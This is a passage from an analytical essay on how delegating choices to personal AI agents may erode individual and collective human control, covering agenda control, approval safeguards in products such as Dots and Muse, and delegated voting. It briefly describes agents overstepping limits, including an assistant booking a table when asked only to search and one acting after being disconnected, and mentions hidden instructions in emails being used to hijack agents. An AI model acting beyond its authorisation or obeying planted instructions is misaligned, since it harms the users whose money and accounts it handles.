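The agent's influence on the conclusion seems to have come mainly through these earlier steps. Its lean on the final recommendation shifted that recommendation by only 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the leans on the analytical steps alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Only 15% of the specialists mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Someone who read the explanations, or watched only the final decision, would have missed most of the agent's influence.

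The experiment involved a small group doing demanding analysis where either option was defensible, so the method applies to grocery shopping but the 86% figure does not. The method could also test Boudreaux's habit of writing down ideas before consulting a model. That habit may offer less protection than one would hope, since the agent's lean made a difference of 53 percentage points in how often specialists switched after taking a side.

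For high-stakes matters such as military operations and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions. On the school committee, reserving three of the five seats for humans would let the humans decide without an AI if they all agreed. Reserving four would let them do so even if one dissented. Under either rule, an AI could still cut ten bids to two.

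### From committees to markets

Most of what personal agents do takes place in markets. Unlike a committee, the market for internet connections has no list of members, no vote and no rule for counting votes, but the idea of a decisive coalition still has some use there. Any group of about 67,000 of the regional internet company's 400,000 customers can put it out of business by leaving, and about 333,000 must stay to keep it open.

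If one firm's agents managed the connections of 80,000 of those customers, the firm alone would be a decisive coalition for closing the company. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate the development of agents, at least at first. An auditor who counted only customers would miss this kind of concentration, so they would also have to count how many customers rely on the same agent.

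Committee members who vote for a provider want that provider to win, whereas the 67,000 customers only want a lower bill. Like Kahn's travellers, the customers can therefore be decisive for an outcome that all of them dislike, so a metric of who can bring about a result does not show whether anyone chose it.

Disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement apply only loosely to personal agents. A household that lets its agent choose a provider no longer makes that decision itself, but unlike a retired committee member, it still has the right to do so. The agent can spend money only because the household allows it to.

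Agenda control carries over best from the school committee to the household. An agent that finds twelve internet offers and shows the household only one has done what the AI did with the committee's bids. Requiring the household to approve every purchase would keep a human in every decision but would not reduce this influence. The agent can exert it without being dishonest or taking a fee from a seller. It might leave out the regional company because its website is hard to read, and a household that would happily have paid $15 more for a local repair crew would never learn that it could.

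Moon and Boudreaux offer a way to measure the erosion of human agency, but they do not report that it has occurred in either committees or markets.

To measure agenda control by personal agents, an auditor would need records of which offers each agent found, which it showed, and why it dropped the rest. The auditor would also need to know how often people asked for more options or chose something the agent had not suggested. Low rates of either would again be ambiguous, so it would help to show a random group of households all twelve offers. If they chose the agent's favourite about as often as households that saw only that one, the shortlist would have made little difference to what people chose. Combining the records across households would show which sellers never reached anyone's shortlist.

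Another way to handle markets is to drop coalitions and measure what each person can do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) does this, though to give AI systems a goal rather than to audit them. It combines each person's power into a total that gives the most weight to those with the least. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. Such a measure needs no voting rule, and it would register the loss to villages whose only provider had closed, even if most households in the region were saving $180 a year. But it could miss a purely collective loss, in which each household has almost as many options as before while residents can no longer decide together which networks to keep.

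## The case for delegating within limits

A household that lets an agent choose its internet provider can still decide what the agent looks for, how much it may spend and whether to keep using the agent. Defenders of delegation argue that control consists of these powers, and that people can keep them without making or watching each choice. They favour bounded delegation, in which a person sets limits on what an agent may do and personally makes any decision outside those limits.

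### Aims, limits and dismissal

People already delegate to one another on these terms. An investor may tell a fund manager to seek steady income and put no more than a tenth of the money into any one company. The investor never hears about most of the trades but can move the money if the results disappoint. A patient agrees to an operation but leaves the choice of stitches to the surgeon. An office manager with a company card can buy paper and toner without asking, up to a monthly limit, and the employer can cancel the card within minutes. Few people would say that the investor, the patient or the employer has lost control, and all of them would probably get worse results if they tried to settle every detail themselves.

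Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control supports this view. They hold that people can control a system without steering its every move. The household could tell its agent to keep the bill down, reject any connection too slow for video calls, avoid contracts longer than a year and ask before cancelling anything. Giving these instructions would take more careful thought than many households have ever given their internet service.

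The comparison with professionals somewhat overstates how accountable AI agents are. Doctors need licences and can face malpractice suits, while fund managers have auditors and legal duties to their clients. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (2026), Miriam Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, argues that before companies release an assistant, they should decide, among other things, who investigates its unauthorised actions, who can halt them and how users get compensation. She notes that California law now stops companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. This gives users in one state part of the protection patients have.

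Dismissing an agent can also fail. One person testing an AI assistant received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account, according to a TechCrunch report that Vogel cites. Even when dismissal works, it only prevents future actions. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but nobody can take back a private message sent to the wrong person, so control over actions like that has to come from limits that apply before the agent acts.

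### Freeing attention

If a household makes 40 small decisions a week and spends two minutes on each, that takes 80 minutes a week, or about 69 hours a year. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promotes the agents as a way to free such time for things the user cares about.

The case for delegating is stronger for collective oversight than it first appears. The terms of a cheaper internet contract don't show whether the regional company is about to close, so the group loses little when households stop reading them. An hour at the regulator's public hearing would do much more for oversight. If one in a hundred of the company's 400,000 customers spent one of their 69 hours there, 4,000 people would attend.

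They might watch television instead of going. OpenAI's statement is advertising, so it isn't evidence of how people use the time. Researchers could test this by giving agents to a random half of a group of volunteers and recording how both halves spend their weeks. Making small decisions also teaches people things they need for larger ones. Someone who has compared a few internet contracts is better prepared to vote in a referendum on public broadband.

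### How people choose now

Defenders of delegation argue that few people shop like the careful buyer critics sometimes compare it with, who reads the labels and knows the local companies. People let contracts renew automatically, buy the detergent their parents bought, and pick the brand they last saw advertised. The regional company in the earlier example may have raised its price to $70 because it expected most customers not to look elsewhere. A household that stays with its provider out of inertia exercises little oversight of it, so it has little to lose by delegating. If the household tells an agent what it wants from a connection, its choice of provider may reflect its own reasons for the first time.

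But agents come with defaults too. A household that never changes its agent's settings has replaced the supermarket's influence with the developer's, which may be harder to notice than a display at the end of an aisle. Delegating within limits improves on habit only if people set the limits themselves or would agree with them on reflection. It would be useful to know what share of users have ever changed a setting, and OpenAI and Meta could easily publish that figure.

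Habit did help keep services like the trains in Ithaca open, but only by luck. Defenders of delegation can fairly say that a group isn't exercising oversight when it depends on its members' laziness.

### Matching the limits to the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), gives the most detailed account of how to delegate well. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does a task, in which authority, responsibility and accountability are transferred along with the work. The parties also need clear roles and boundaries, a clear statement of intent and some way to establish trust. By this standard, a user who types "sort out my internet" and connects a bank account has given the agent authority but has done little to assign responsibility and accountability, set boundaries, clarify intent or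 establish trust.

The framework covers AI systems that delegate to each other or to people, as well as people who delegate to AI. It lists eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Four of them matter most for personal agents:

- Criticality is how bad the consequences of failure would be. A wrong brand of pasta hardly matters, while a missed insurance payment can.
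- Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A price is easy to verify. The claim that a hotel is the nicest in town is not.
- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible, and they want stricter controls on the second.
- Subjectivity is how much success depends on taste. A subjective task needs a person to say what they want and to give feedback along the way.

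An agent can have wide freedom to compare internet prices, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. It should have less freedom to write to the household's landlord. Tomašev and colleagues argue that oversight should vary with the task. They draw on contingency theory, the view in management research that no single structure suits every organisation. In stable conditions, fixed checks may be enough. Under high uncertainty, they prefer that agents turn to a person when a problem comes up, rather than stop at checkpoints chosen in advance.

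They also borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For AI, this is the number of agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The number depends on the task, and they do not give a figure. The idea suggests that each extra request for approval takes time and may also lower the quality of attention that other requests get.

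The framework includes a warning about the agents. Someone who accepts another's authority develops a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without thinking critically. A new clerk who files whatever arrives unless it is plainly illegal has a wide zone. In current AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model complies with anything that does not trigger a hard violation.

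A wide zone is more dangerous when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the household asks its agent to cut spending on subscriptions. The agent tells a second agent to cancel everything the family has not opened for 60 days, and the second tells a third to close the accounts. One of those accounts stores the grandparent's medical scans, which nobody has opened since spring. Each instruction looks harmless and no agent has a reason to refuse, but the family loses scans it would have kept.

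Tomašev and colleagues propose "dynamic cognitive friction" as a remedy. An agent should recognise when the context makes a permissible request ambiguous enough to challenge or to check with a human. The third agent would then ask whether the family really wants to delete the scans. This is a goal for designers, though, and it conflicts with the product's main attraction. The agent would have to ask often enough to avoid deleting the scans, but not so often that the family has to take back its 69 hours of work.

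### How Dots, ChatGPT Wallet and Muse set limits

Companies now sell versions of bounded delegation. With Dots, the user first sets goals and defines what a Dot may do on its own. Between conversations, the Dot can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks, but this unprompted research is read-only, as Southern reported in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026). When working unprompted, a Dot may read the internet bill and find a cheaper offer, but may not cancel the contract. It can still influence the household by choosing which offers to mention, and a read-only limit does not prevent this form of agenda control.

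Actions come under tighter control. Users can set their preferences in advance through Custom Rules, and OpenAI has added a separate check before a Dot acts. A standing rule is an advance instruction to always allow a type of action, always refuse it or always refer it to the user. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests a natural place for such a rule, between finding a better deal on an internet bill and signing up with the new provider. A household could always allow the first and have the Dot refer the second to a person. Whether agents obey such rules is a question for experiments.

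Payments have their own procedure. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States, and Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, describes how a purchase works:

1. The user adds a payment card once.
2. A Dot helps to find the items and prepare the order.
3. The user reviews the items, sees the total and selects a card.
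4. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as a fingerprint or face scan.
5. The wallet pays with a token, a substitute code that stands in for the card's details, and produces a record of the purchase.

The fourth step is runtime approval, the user's yes or no to a single action just before the agent takes it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the wallet as the first to both hide card details from agents and require a security check for every purchase. The agent receives a token instead of the card number, which limits the damage if the agent is compromised. A fingerprint check proves that the right person was holding the phone, but not that they read the order. Field data on approvals are better evidence of whether users read orders than a product description is.

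In a statement that Steele quotes, OpenAI says it expects users eventually to set limits on how much an agent may spend, on what and when, with stronger safeguards. Users would approve everything within those limits in advance, instead of being asked about every purchase. This is still bounded delegation, and it may be the more sensible kind for a household that buys the same groceries every week. But the user would have to foresee bad purchases when setting the limits, instead of recognising one on the screen. A limit of $150 a week on groceries would stop an agent from ordering a television, but not from moving the whole $150 to a different shop.

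Meta's agent Muse plans each task and carries out the plan once the user authorises it, while a separate agent called Sentinel helps ensure that Muse does nothing online without approval (Schenck, 2026, *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*). Meta built the system on the assumption that someone may be attacking the agent through the data it reads, for example by hiding instructions in an email. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains the main precautions. Each user's Muse has its own cloud computer, where it works in an isolated compartment without access to the user's real passwords. All its dealings with the outside world go through Sentinel, which it cannot override.

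The isolation matters because an instruction to an agent works only if the agent follows it. An employer can ask the office manager to spend no more than $500 a month, or have the bank decline the card above that limit. Sentinel is like the bank's limit in that it doesn't rely on the agent's compliance. Its weakness is that it guards against unapproved actions, so there is no obvious reason it would block a bad contract that the user had authorised.

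Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta, writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" but expects the safeguards to make them less frequent and less damaging. Meta also offers outsiders up to $130,000 for showing that hidden instructions can hijack one user's agent, which suggests that it takes the possibility seriously.

Requiring approval slows an agent down. According to the news site Mathrubhumi, Muse needs the user's approval for every payment or outgoing message, so it can work only as fast as the user answers notifications. A person who has to approve 30 messages a day may see little point in having an agent, and companies that compete on convenience have a reason to ask for approval less often.

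### When checking pays

Asking less often can be the right decision. A check is worth making when

probability of an error × loss from the error > cost of checking.

Suppose an agent books a restaurant table and has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong evening, in which case the user loses a $30 deposit. Leaving the booking unchecked costs the user

0.01 × $30 = $0.30

on average. Checking it against the family calendar takes two minutes. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, that costs about $0.67, so the user is right not to check. This person hasn't become complacent, and would be 37 cents worse off per booking by being more careful.

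Checking becomes worthwhile for someone who values their time at less than $9 an hour or stands to lose more than about $67. Vogel recounts a *Forbes* report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee. At that stake, a two-minute check is worthwhile if errors happen more than once in 300 bookings.

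By the same rule, a quick approval can be worthwhile even if it is not very reliable. A glance at the screen and a fingerprint take perhaps five seconds, which cost this user less than three cents. If the glance catches one in ten wrong evenings, it saves three cents on average, which is more than it costs. The two-minute check would cost more than it saves even if it caught every mistake.

If a mistake costs $30 and a check costs $0.67, checking costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 2.2%. But it is hard for a user to know whether the rate is that low. To be 95% confident, they would have to check 134 bookings in a row without finding a mistake, which would take most people years of dinner bookings. Tomašev and colleagues call for trust calibration, which means matching trust in an agent to its actual abilities, and add that current models tend to be overconfident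 even when they are wrong. A single household can't do this well from its own experience. The firm that runs the agent has records of millions of tasks and could publish the error rate for each type.

People also need to notice an error before they can count it. The security firm Manifold keeps a public record of incidents involving AI agents, and Vogel reports that the median incident took 70 days to come to light. Security controls detected only 11 of the 59 incidents. These incidents were probably more serious and better hidden than a wrong dinner booking. But many shops accept returns for only about a month, so a purchase that seems reversible may be final by the time someone notices the problem.

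### Costs that fall on other people

The user's calculation leaves out the restaurant. Suppose that when a party fails to appear, the restaurant keeps the $30 deposit but still loses another $50 because the table stays empty. With a 1% chance of an error, this adds an expected cost of $0.50 per booking. The total expected loss is then

$0.30 + $0.50 = $0.80,

which is more than the $0.67 that a check costs. Checking would now pay for the user and the restaurant taken together, but it still wouldn't pay for the user, who bears only $0.30 of the loss.

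Over a million bookings, users who don't check save about $667,000 worth of time and lose $300,000 in deposits, for a net gain of about $367,000. Restaurants lose $500,000. Although every user has set sensible limits on their agent, users and restaurants together are about $133,000 worse off than if every user had checked.

A restaurant can correct this by raising the deposit to $80, so that the user faces the whole $0.80 and has a reason to check. A 50-cent booking fee would not have the same effect, because the user would pay it even if the agent booked the right evening. The firm that runs the agents might do better still by automatically comparing each booking with the user's calendar. If it could do this for five cents per booking, almost nobody would need to spend two minutes checking. The firm would have a stronger reason to build this check if it had to compensate restaurants for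 its agents' mistakes.

The regional internet company is a harder case because the agents cause damage without making mistakes. A more careful check would only confirm to each household that switching was a good idea. The villages that lose their only network have no contract with the households that left, so they cannot ask for a deposit.

The safeguards in *Intelligent AI Delegation* might not catch this either if a designer applied them to one task at a time. A single switch is easy to verify, the household can reverse it, and it isn't ambiguous enough to make an agent stop and ask. Yet 67,000 such switches can permanently close a network. Limits that suit a household can therefore still fail to account for how its decisions affect other people.

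Fund management, one of the models for bounded delegation, has the same gap. Savers who put money into an index fund keep good control of it, since they choose the fund, know the fees and can sell. But the fund's managers usually cast the votes that its shares carry at company meetings. Because millions of savers made the same reasonable choice, a few large fund companies now hold considerable voting power over much of American business, which hardly any saver intended. Some of these companies have begun to let investors choose among voting policies, a limit the original arrangement lacked, but they did so only after this power had built up.

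Some businesses have started to set their own limits on personal agents. Steele reports that Amazon moved almost immediately to block Muse from shopping on its site, and that United Airlines announced a policy in November restricting agents' access to its digital platforms. These companies are protecting their own interests, which may include showing customers advertisements, and they can do so because the agents have to use their websites. A village at the end of the regional company's cable has no such way to block agents, so its interests will affect the switching only if a regulator or the firm that runs the agents sets a limit on its behalf.

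## The case that agents can strengthen collective choice

The villages at the end of the regional company's cable could defend themselves if somebody organised them. That person would have to find the households that depend on the network, get them to agree on a demand, and press the company or the regulator before the closure. Hardly anyone has the time. Optimists about personal agents think agents could do most of this work, giving people a say in matters where they now have none.

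### Cheap bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining were cheap. A factory could pay its neighbours to put up with some smoke, and both sides would be better off than if smoke were banned or unrestricted. But the costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them, which economists call transaction costs, are usually more than the deal is worth.

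In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that agents could remove most of the obstacles to bargaining. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child quotes a price for diesel lorries to use their street, and a delivery lorry's agent either pays it or reroutes the lorry. In another, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition that names a single price for accepting the increase.

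In the earlier Ithaca example, 10,000 residents would each have paid $30 a year to keep a railway that was $200,000 short. Agents could have helped by collecting pledges in an afternoon, under a contract that took effect only if the pledges covered the full shortfall.

Even when communication is easy, people may still lie about what they want. The line survives if 6,667 residents pay their full $30, so each of the 10,000 can hope to be among the 3,333 who pay nothing and still have a train when it snows. If too many tell their agents to report no interest, the line closes. A compulsory charge avoids this, but it requires a vote and a government.

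Krier discusses the opposite problem, in which people ask for too much. If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street, one of them can demand an absurd sum. He suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for all. He thinks this gives homeowners a reason to be honest, because exaggerating risks losing the deal without increasing anyone's payment. But if everyone must consent and all receive the same amount, the highest figure determines the payment. A homeowner who would accept $6,000, when no neighbour needs more, could enter $9,000 and gain $3,000 if the developer agrees. Krier's second safeguard, a tax on whatever value an owner claims, would make exaggeration expensive.

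Krier also accepts that bargaining depends on who starts with which rights. Residents with a right to clean air are paid to give it up, while residents without one must pay a factory to stop polluting, and a poor farmer may sell cheaply because he needs the cash. He would leave these starting rights to law and democratic politics. He wants the state to enforce contracts and forbid catastrophic risks, and suggests vouchers so that poorer people can afford agents. On questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give each person an equal vote instead of letting the highest bidder win. On this account, agents would make many collective choices easier to carry out, but people would still need a working democracy to set the rules.

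Some transaction costs are also useful because, as a reader who commented on the essay pointed out, overcoming them can show what someone really wants. A council learns more from 4,000 people who give up an evening for a hearing than from 4,000 messages that agents sent automatically.

Some economists and research funders have similar expectations. The economics chapter *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs, and that the results will depend partly on whether agents can work across platforms. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions agents that represent people faithfully and can cheaply mobilise, negotiate and verify on their behalf.

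One small experiment suggests that groups of agents need more than negotiating ability to trade well. Imas and Krishnan gave each AI agent in a group one good and made it want another, then let the agents barter. Pairs traded easily, but with 8 to 12 agents fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. Letting the agents issue IOUs also helped little, and the IOUs never came to be used as money. When the researchers added money and an exchange where agents could post bids, every agent got what it wanted. Newer models may barter better, but the number of possible pairs still grows with the square of the group's size, so a coalition of 10,000 residents would probably need somebody to build an exchange first.

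### Votes for small shareholders

Company votes are a more modest place to start, because the rules already exist and most small investors have almost no influence on the outcome. When people invest through funds, the fund managers usually vote without knowing what the investors want. Some funds now offer a choice of voting policies, such as one based on environmental goals or religious guidelines, but only 2% of eligible investors took up the offer in a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) argues that most investors lack the time and expertise to take part, and that a ready-made policy cannot represent an investor who supports climate measures except in the industry where they work.

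Another proposal is for an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors to draft guidelines for the fund manager. This would give a few people time to think but leave out everyone else. Fulay and colleagues propose an AI representative for each investor. It would learn the investor's views from questions and open-ended interviews, then estimate the probability that the investor would support each proposal. The fund would add up these estimates, weighted by how much each person has invested.

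Take a fund with three investors, who hold 45%, 30% and 25% of it. Their representatives put the chance that they support a proposal at 90%, 20% and 40%. Estimated support is then

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 56.5%.

If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, only the first investor counts as a yes, and support drops to 45%. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round and whether the fund should split its votes in proportion or cast them all with the majority. If it casts them all with the majority, rounding would switch the fund from supporting the proposal to opposing it, so a technical setting that no investor has heard of could decide the vote.

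They acknowledge the risk of gradual disempowerment, but point to what they call the retail investor paradox. People who now hardly take part have little influence to lose, so an AI representative trained on their preferences could give them more. This is a good argument as long as the representatives are accurate, which researchers could test by asking investors how they would vote on real proposals. In a more ambitious version, the AI predicts how investors would vote if they had studied the question thoroughly. This is harder to check, because an investor who disagrees with such a vote cannot easily show that the prediction was wrong.

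Fulay and colleagues propose that the AI notify investors of each vote, explain it and accept corrections. They also worry that people might pay even less attention once a representative was voting for them. Their proposal is untested, but another group has observed what users do with such controls.

### Habermolt

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website of that name, where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. It works as follows:

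1. The agent interviews the user and writes what it considers worth keeping into a memory, a text document that it draws on in every discussion.
2. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views.
3. In each, it writes a short opinion for the user. It may also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
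4. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the site combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and relies on the larger majorities when the results form a cycle.
5. The winner stands as the group's consensus until a new statement or a correction changes the result.

Users don't have to be present, or even know which discussions their agents have joined. They can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that an AI judge rates most likely to misrepresent them. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, and it interviews them on that topic first.

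By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, although nearly all of the agents had substantial memories. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive either. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own views on a topic replace the agent's information about its user. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may already have more unusual views.

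Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. Some of the others may have read their agents' opinions and agreed with them, but with so few revisions, the site can't rely on users to catch mistakes. Correcting an agent's memory affects only future discussions. If an agent has misstated its user's view in 50 discussions, the user has to find and fix each one, so the problem gets worse the more the agent does. The site also can't tell whether a user who edits an opinion is correcting the agent or has changed their mind.

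The consensus statements may also be hard for policymakers to act on. Low and colleagues had two AI models judge statements produced by the site's procedure and by nine others. The judges rated the site's statements the most representative of the opinions, but gave them averages of only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easy they were to act on. A single AI told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Since the judges read opinions that agents had written, a high score for representativeness doesn't show that the human users would have recognised the statement as theirs.

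### How people rate being represented

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 746 American participants each took part in three exercises on how to divide a budget among AI policy priorities. In the first, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy by itself. Participants rated the exercises 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10 on average, in that order.

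On a separate satisfaction questionnaire, representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. On the ratings out of 10, in which participants compared the options directly, it closed a little over half the gap. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". These results are encouraging for people who would otherwise have no say. But satisfaction doesn't measure influence, and nobody in the study had to supervise an agent for months.

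Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that even an accurate representative is no substitute for taking part. They say deliberation is valuable largely because participants learn, come to understand opponents and change their own minds, none of which happens if they stay away. They would use AI to translate, summarise and ask probing questions, while people state their own views and reach their own conclusions. Anthis and colleagues found some support for the argument that people should take part themselves. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part in person and 13.9 when an agent did so for them, a real but small difference. The proposal of Enríquez and colleagues would also take participants' time, and lack of time was the reason for using representatives.

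### When delegated votes go wrong

Suppose 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, such as which of two flood barriers will hold. If each person has a 60% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because more than half of them are unlikely to be wrong at once. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785.

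Suppose an agent becomes available that is right 80% of the time. Any member who follows it raises their own chance of being right from 60% to 80%. If all 101 members follow it, the group relies on a single judgement, so its chance of being right falls to 80%. The group then makes the wrong choice about ten times as often as before, even though each member is better informed.

The damage starts well before everyone follows the agent. If the others continue to vote independently, the group's chances are:

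| Voters who follow the agent | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9% |
| 3 | 98.3% |
| 10 | 96.1% |
| 20 | 86.7% |
| 51 or more | 80.0% |

A few followers help because they give a better judge more weight. But with 20 followers, the group loses most of the advantage of voting, even though 81 people still decide for themselves.

Liquid democracy lets each voter either vote or pass their vote to someone else, who can pass it on again. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021), in *Liquid Democracy*, looked for a delegation rule that sometimes makes a group more accurate and never does serious harm in a large group. They proved that no rule does both if each voter looks only at the people they know, even assuming that people delegate only to those who know more. For any such rule that sometimes helps, there is some network of acquaintances in which too many votes end up with a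 few people. A central authority can avoid this by limiting how many votes one person may hold.

Delegated votes have become concentrated in practice. In the German Pirate Party, which used liquid democracy for internal decisions, a linguistics professor collected so many delegated votes that *Der Spiegel* compared his vote to a decree.

Later work is more hopeful. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) assumes that voters can delegate to anyone, because people may have heard of experts they don't know personally. It proves that delegation then meets both requirements under several plausible patterns of behaviour, for instance when everyone is equally likely to delegate and better-informed people are somewhat more likely to receive votes. The proof requires that delegation raise average competence by a definite amount, and that the largest bloc of votes grow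 more slowly than the electorate, so that its share becomes negligible when the electorate is very large.

A popular AI agent could easily break the second condition. If one model advises 30% of voters, its bloc is 30% of the electorate whether a thousand people vote or a million. This matters less if each agent faithfully reports its user's view, because the votes still come from separate judgements. The similar opinions on Habermolt are a reason to doubt that agents always do this.

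Using several agents helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If the 101 voters are split about evenly among nine such agents, each right 80% of the time, the group is again right 98% of the time. But *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) shows why averages like 80% can be misleading. It studies votes in which people delegate before a public report makes some delegates more reliable and others less.

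Suppose the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. The 101 voters ignore it, and each is right 60% of the time. They could instead delegate to 101 experts who are each right 90% of the time after an accurate report and 45% after a misleading one. Each voter seems to gain, because the experts average 67.5%. But the experts' majority, though almost certainly right after an accurate report, is right only about 16% of the time after a misleading one, because most of the experts tend to be wrong together. Delegating therefore lowers the group's overall chance of being right from 98% to about 58%, even though no expert holds more than one vote. Agents that read the same doctored web page could fail in the same way. Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious remedy is to delegate only to someone who would be more reliable than the voter whether the report is accurate or misleading.

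People also seem to delegate too readily. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, proved that in a group with known experts, a limited amount of delegation can always make the decision more accurate. In their laboratory test, each group of five had one expert who was right 70% of the time and four members whose private information was right between 50% and 70% of the time. Ideally, about one in five of the non-experts would delegate, raising the group's accuracy from 71.7% to 73.1%. If all of them delegated, accuracy would drop to the expert's 70%.

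Participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have. The researchers used the data to simulate many more group decisions. When delegation and voting by everyone gave different answers, voting by everyone was right more than two-thirds of the time. A second experiment, in which people judged which way dots were moving on a screen, also favoured voting by everyone. People probably delegate too much because someone with 55% accuracy compares it with the expert's 70% and forgets that others are delegating too. The differences in accuracy were small, and all the delegates were human. But users make the same comparison when they decide whether an agent knows better than they do.

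When Mooers and colleagues let people abstain instead, people abstained at about the ideal rate. An agent with little evidence about its user's view could therefore do more good by abstaining than by guessing. Habermolt's agents are meant to abstain in this way when they choose which discussions to join.

These results all assume that one answer is right for everyone. That may be true of a decision about a flood barrier, but not of whether a town should pay to keep its trains. When people want different things, the main danger is that an agent misstates what its user wants, and a more knowledgeable agent could still do that.

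### Stronger representatives for firms and states

Even a perfectly loyal agent has to deal with other people's agents. Jan Kulveit, who helped formulate the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, makes this objection in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*. If individuals get AI representatives, companies and governments will get them too, and will be able to pay for much more computing power. He thinks personal representatives are worth having but help only slightly.

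Kulveit argues that clever individuals have sometimes had a chance against big companies, despite the companies' better lawyers, because companies have so far had to think with human brains. Someone with a cheap model would probably lose every time to a company with the best one. A company can also design its agents to share information and pursue one strategy, while millions of personal agents serve users who want different things. He concludes that people need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

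Anthis and colleagues found direct evidence that an agent's influence depends on which model it runs on. In 5,947 simulated discussions, they randomly varied which model represented each person and what instructions it had. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 moved the final budget closer to their person's wishes than agents on any of the four other models, and those on Mistral Large did worst. Agents also had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Anyone can instruct an agent to write longer messages, but some people can't afford the best model. The people in these discussions were simulated, and the differences between models were smaller when all the models came from one company.

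One answer from readers of Kulveit's essay was that personal agents can also coordinate, and do it better than human negotiators, when their users share values. That fits Krier's 10,000 residents, who all want less smoke. It fits the regional internet company's customers less well, because most of them want a lower bill and only the villages need the network.

Another reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful agent and have these agents debate under fixed rules. Equal agents would remove the advantage of money within the debate, but companies could still use stronger models to lobby the officials who run the system. The plan also needs a trustworthy state, so it is closer to Kulveit's conclusion than to a refutation of it.

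The objection has less force where rules fix how much each person counts. A fund company with the best model cannot give itself more shares, and an investor with 45% of a fund keeps that weight whichever model predicts their vote. The side with the stronger model could still win by persuading other people or drafting the proposals. No such rule protects the weaker side in open bargaining. A skilled company agent could learn the lowest payment each of the 10,000 residents would accept and offer separate deals to just enough of them to break the coalition.

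## Whether people keep watching their agents

Few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents, perhaps because they had stopped reading what the agents wrote. The argument that small delegations add up to a loss of control depends on this kind of inattention. Researchers have tested for it for more than thirty years, first with people supervising simulated aircraft systems and more recently with programmers supervising AI agents.

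### Complacency and bias

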